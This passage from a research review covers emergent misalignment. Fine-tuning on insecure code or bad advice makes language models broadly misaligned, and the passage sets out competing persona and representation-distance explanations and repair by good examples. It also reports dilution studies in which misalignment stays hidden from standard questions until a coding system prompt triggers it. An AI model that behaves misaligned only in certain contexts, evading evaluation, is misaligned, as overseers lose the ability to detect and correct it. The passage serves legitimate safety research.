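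Nothing here suggests that LIMA was misaligned in this way. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, and these models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. The correctness of answers in a small set can therefore affect more than a model's accuracy. The s1 team got strong mathematics scores from a thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, but those scores don't measure behaviour outside mathematics. Failed attempts at a problem may also affect a model differently from answers written to mislead.

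### Villains in the pretraining data

Wang and colleagues' explanation fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this helps the model match the training answers, and the character's other behaviors become more likely too.

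To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million pretraining documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

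In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning prompts in the base model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were instead prompted to adopt an evil character showed no such pattern.

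Li and colleagues found that the same content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code rather than as advice. A direction in the model's activity associated with misalignment from insecure code did not transfer to a model trained on bad medical advice, and removing it made that model worse.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. In that study, a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how well it would behave on a prompt afterwards.

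The two explanations may be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character mostly on prompts that resemble the training data. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested them on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is better. Both explanations rely on what the model had learned before the harmful fine-tuning.

### Good examples as a repair

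A few good examples might restore a model's behaviour after a few thousand bad ones have spoiled it. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. About 120 examples removed nearly all the misalignment on their main test. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%, which suggests that good behaviour can also spread beyond the subject of the examples. On a broader set of tests, some behaviours didn't fully return to normal. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

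*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how meaningful such quick repairs are. In its experiments, a handful of good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment, but much of this effect depended on differences in response length between the good and bad data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This is a reason to check whether Wang and colleagues' repair had the same flaw.

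Developers can also mix good data with bad from the start. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,000 examples and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat data, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

Dilution may hide the problem, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless responses. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions even when much of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, all three models gave misaligned answers, and they did so more often when the training had included more insecure code. Three hundred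 clean answers to the standard questions would not have revealed this, because the failures depended on a context that those questions lacked.
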